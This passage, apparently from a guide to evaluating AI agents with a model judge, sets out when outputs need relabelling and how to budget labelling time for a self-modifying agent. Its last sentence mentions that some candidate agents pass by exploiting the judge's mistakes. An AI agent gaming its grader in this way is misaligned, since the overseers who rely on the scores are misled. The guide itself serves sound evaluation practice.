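| What changed | What to redo |
|---|---|
| Judge model or prompt | Run the new judge on the outputs that already have labels |
| Agent | Label a new sample of the agent's outputs |
| Mix of requests | Reweight the results by type of request, and label more of any type with few labels |
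| Policy or grading criteria | Relabel the affected outputs |

A change of judge is the easiest change to handle because it requires no new labels. But if the shop uses its labels to choose among several judge prompts, it needs a separate set of labelled outputs to estimate the chosen prompt's errors.

Labelling takes the most staff time when the agent is new, and a self-modifying agent produces new versions constantly. At two and a half hours per candidate, 50 candidates would take 125 hours. The shop can reduce this by using development tasks, code checks and the unlabelled judge to discard weak candidates, and labelling only those it might promote. The remaining candidates need fresh labels more than the discarded ones, because some of them passed by exploiting the judge's mistakes.
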